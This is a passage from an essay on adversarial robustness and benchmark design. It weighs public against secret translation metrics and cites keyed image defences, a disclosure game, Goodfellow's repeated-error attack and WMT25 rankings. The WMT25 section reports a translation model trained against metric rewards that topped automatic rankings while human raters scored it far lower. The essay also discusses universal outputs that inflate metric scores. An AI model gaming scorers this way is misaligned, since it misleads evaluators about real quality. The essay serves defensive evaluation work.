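The key search in the last column starts from a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier becomes more accurate. A block contains 48 values, so there are about 3 × 10¹³ ways to choose which half to invert. An attacker could never try them all, but each small improvement in accuracy leads towards a useful key. FFX encryption has the same number of choices and withstood the search, so a large number of keys is not enough to make a secret safe.

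Publishing the weights would have ruined the inversion defence, so publication does not always make a defence stronger. But AprilPyone and Kiya found the weakness by assuming that attackers had the weights, and they could make and test that assumption without releasing anything.

Their results also depend on the attacker never seeing what the classifier outputs when it uses the correct key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) makes the same assumption for another keyed defence, and tests that defence against an attacker who tries 100,000 random keys. A benchmark cannot meet this condition because it must score submissions correctly and report the scores. When Iijima and colleagues let the attacker query classifiers that used the correct keys, Square Attack succeeded almost every time.

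Their remedy is to answer each query with the average output of at least three of the four classifiers, chosen at random. Accuracy under Square Attack then rose from 1.54 to 76.50 per cent. As with other randomized classifiers, the defence is probably less robust than a standard attack suggests.

A text benchmark could publish the code and most of the training data for its metric, then train the official copy in secret. Changing only the random starting parameters would probably do little to prevent gaming, since most attacks on the image classifier that Crawford and colleagues studied also affected separately trained copies. The official copy would have to learn something different, for example from human ratings that nobody else has seen.

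### A game about disclosure

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tested whether concealment helps a defender in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 18 of 181 models as surrogates and the rest as targets. Only some of the models were defended, for instance by adversarial training.

Attacks on a given target worked better when the surrogate had the same defence status as the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the error rate by an average of 71.4 percentage points for undefended targets, but only 2.5 points for defended ones. Attacks built on a moderately robust defended surrogate raised it by 20.9 points for undefended targets and 9.0 points for defended ones. A few weak attacks did not follow this pattern. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing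 whether the target is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues test how much this knowledge helps by treating the attack as a game in which each side chooses a defended or an undefended model. The table shows the target's error rate, including ordinary mistakes, under the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet. The attacker wants to raise this rate and the defender wants to lower it.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
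|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender reveals its choice of model, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The error rate is then 58.16 per cent for an undefended target and 36.41 per cent for a defended one, so the defender chooses a defended model.

If the defender keeps its choice secret, it can do slightly better by choosing at random. Suppose it uses an undefended model with probability 0.2153. An attacker with an undefended surrogate then achieves an average error rate of

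0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 ≈ 36.07 per cent,

and an attacker with a defended surrogate achieves

0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 36.07 per cent.

Neither surrogate is better, so the attacker cannot exploit the defender's habits. Secrecy leaves the defender 0.34 points better off. In game theory, the secret version is a Nash game, where each side chooses without seeing the other's move. The open version is a Stackelberg game, where one side moves first and the other responds.

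The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These effects are tiny, and a different selection of models could easily change them.

Openness also cannot help the defender in this game. Fenaux and colleagues point out that, under their rules, the attacker never does worse when the defender reveals its choice. The rules leave out outsiders who discover a flaw and tell the owner, and getting such reports is the main reason for publishing.

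The defender benefits from hiding the outcome of the random choice. It could announce the probabilities in advance and still hold the attacker to 36.07 per cent, since neither surrogate does better against them. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle well, because the method is public and the secret is small. A fixed benchmark benefits less from this approach, because the owner chooses only once and entrants can work out the choice from later scores.

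The experiment covers only transfer attacks on images, and the defender conceals only whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues exclude query attacks because an owner can limit queries. The experiment also doesn't test publishing or withholding a model's weights as a strategy. The results suggest that secrecy can make a given model slightly harder to attack. For text metrics, the matching effect may matter more than the game, because an entrant who learns which pretrained network and ratings went into a private metric can choose a similar public metric as the surrogate.

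### Why a fixed scorer is easy to exploit repeatedly

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attack that needs no gradient, surrogate or perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image again and again. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m submissions the share of errors is therefore about

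(m − 1/r) / m.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error. If the attacker makes 10,000 submissions, the other 9,950 are all errors, so the classifier is wrong 99.5 per cent of the time. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5 per cent, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually leaves the rate of ordinary errors unchanged or slightly higher. Randomizing the classifier's answers doesn't help much either. If a classifier gets an image wrong 60 per cent of the time, an attacker can submit that image repeatedly and get a 60 per cent error rate.

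A universal output is the equivalent for a text metric, and it is worse in one respect because the same text earns a high score for every source sentence. Reducing the number of such texts makes the first one harder to find but doesn't stop people from using the ones they already know.

Goodfellow also explains why it matters whether attackers can practise in private. Someone who tries to get past a facial recognition system by wearing glasses with a misleading pattern may be arrested after a few failures if a guard is watching. If the same system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and try thousands of patterns at home. Benchmark entrants can practise against a public metric in the same way, while a private metric with a strict limit on submissions allows them only a few attempts.

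His proposed solution is a model that keeps changing after its developers deploy it, so that an input that worked one day may fail the next. This is the opposite of a fixed benchmark. An annual benchmark's organizers can compromise by replacing the metric every year and publishing the old one, so that outsiders can study its flaws once it is no longer used for scoring.

The organisers can then make some comparisons across years if they keep every entrant's output. Suppose a system from 2026 scored 82 on the 2026 metric, and a system from 2028 scores 79 on the 2028 metric. Readers can't tell from these scores which system is better, but the organisers can compare the two by running the 2028 metric on both systems' translations of the 2026 test. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 test is public by 2028, and the newer system may have trained on it.

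### Scores that other people can reproduce

A benchmark also needs scores that people can check and that will still be available years later. Public weights are the simplest way to provide both. Anyone can recompute an entrant's score, and once enough people have downloaded the file, its owner cannot change or withdraw it.

A hosted judge, which runs only on its provider's computers, offers neither guarantee. The provider may alter the model or the software around it, or retire the model. Nobody can then score a new system on the same scale as the old ones. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic ranking that combined three trained metrics with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Other researchers can preserve and rerun Command A because its weights are downloadable, but they depend on OpenAI to keep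 GPT-4.1 available.

The organisers also evaluated translations by the two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. A judge may give higher scores to text in its own style, and outsiders have fewer ways to investigate this when the judge is hosted.

Organisers can detect some changes in a hosted judge by sending it the same few hundred texts every month and comparing the scores, but this does not let them restore the old version. They can also ask the owner of a private metric to deposit the weights with a university or another third party, which would keep the benchmark running if the owner lost interest.

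Reproducible scores can still be hard to compare over time. The WMT25 ranking rescales its combined score so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N, so a system's score depends on which other systems entered. The organisers had also changed the set of metrics since 2024. Even an unchanged metric can lose its meaning if the reference translations also stay fixed. Kim and colleagues note that the human reference did not come first in any of the 2024 WMT evaluations that used detailed error marking. As systems improve, a benchmark with fixed references increasingly compares good translations with references that are worse.

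### Human ratings as the final ruling

WMT deals with gaming by letting people overrule the metrics. In 2025 it evaluated 60 systems (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It used the automatic ranking mainly to choose about 18 systems for each language pair, then based the official order on human ratings of their translations.

The two rankings differed most visibly for Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. The table shows its human ratings for four of the pairs where it came first. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the places count the human reference translation as an entry.

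| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Place | Best system, human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11th–16th | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5th | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8th–12th | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Italian | 78.7 | 1st–4th | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GemTrans) |

The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it by reinforcement learning, with xCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge as rewards. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and the same judging prompt with different language models. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the discrepancy. If so, it is a case of metric interference through related metrics, and keeping the weights of the organisers' own versions secret would not have reduced it. The system also did well with human raters, who placed it first among the small open models in ten language pairs.

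The Egyptian Arabic result probably has a more specific cause. The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task required the Egyptian dialect. Quality-estimation metrics typically don't receive the name of the target language, so they can't penalise this. In the separate scores that Kocmi and colleagues published, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, while both LLM judges, whose prompt named the target language, scored it below GPT-4.1. But even the GPT-4.1 judge gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, while human raters gave it 3.2.

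Human ratings take a lot of time and have serious flaws of their own. Judging from the average time per passage, the 2025 ratings for 14 of the language pairs took about 2,100 hours. Raters also often disagreed. On passages that every rater for a language pair scored, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, though it was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had just three raters. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian ratings found that raters had left some made-up words unmarked and had taken many points off some translations only for using the Latin alphabet. The size of that penalty varied widely.

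Automatic scorers can now agree with a group of raters more closely than many individual raters do. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which presents a family of translation models, compares its scorer TransRubric with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric scored 59.91 per cent, ahead of seven of the annotators, whose average was 54.7 per cent. This is a good reason to use such a scorer for ordinary translations, but it doesn't show what would happen if entrants trained against it. Many fallible raters have an advantage in that case, because entrants cannot query them millions of times.

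Automatic metrics also still affected the official results in 2025. Systems outside the 18 or so chosen for human evaluation kept their automatic rank as their official result, and an entrant with an inflated score could take a better system's place in that evaluation. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to release no preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned a new, contrastive rating method, and many language pairs were to have no human reference. These changes may well make the 2026 results more reliable, but they make them harder to compare with those from 2025.

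### Five designs compared

The table compares five ways of running a benchmark. Real benchmarks can combine them.

| Design | Gaming | Checking by outsiders | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, frozen metric | Easiest, since entrants can search in private and reuse known flaws for years | Anyone can attack the metric and recompute scores | Exact scale, though scores mean less once entrants exploit the metric |
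| Secret, frozen metric with few submissions | Slower, but surrogates and universal outputs can still work | Depends on auditors, unless the owner later releases the weights | Exact scale for as long as the owner runs the same file |
| Public recipe, secretly trained metric | Depends on how much the secret changes what the metric learns | Outsiders can attack similar copies but not the official one | Exact until the secret leaks, then a new scale begins |
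| New metric each round, old one released | Known flaws expire if the new metric doesn't share them | Complete, but only after the round ends | Requires rescoring old outputs |
| Human ratings decide | Hard to win with nonsense or the wrong language | Others can inspect the ratings but cannot repeat them exactly | Weak, because raters and methods change |

Whether to make a metric's parameters public depends largely on what entrants stand to gain. A research group that uses a metric to compare its own experiments has little reason to cheat and benefits more from exact, reproducible scores than from secrecy. For a contest with prize money or commercial prestige, a public frozen metric is a poor way to pick a winner, since a single known universal output could decide the result. Replacing the metric each round and having people rate the leading entries is safer.

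A long-running leaderboard could keep the same public metric and spend a small budget on human ratings to check it. Each year the organisers would ask raters to compare translations from the current top system with those from the top system of a few years earlier, without saying which is which. If the metric shows a large gain but the raters see no difference, the organisers should mark the point after which higher scores no longer count as evidence of better translation.
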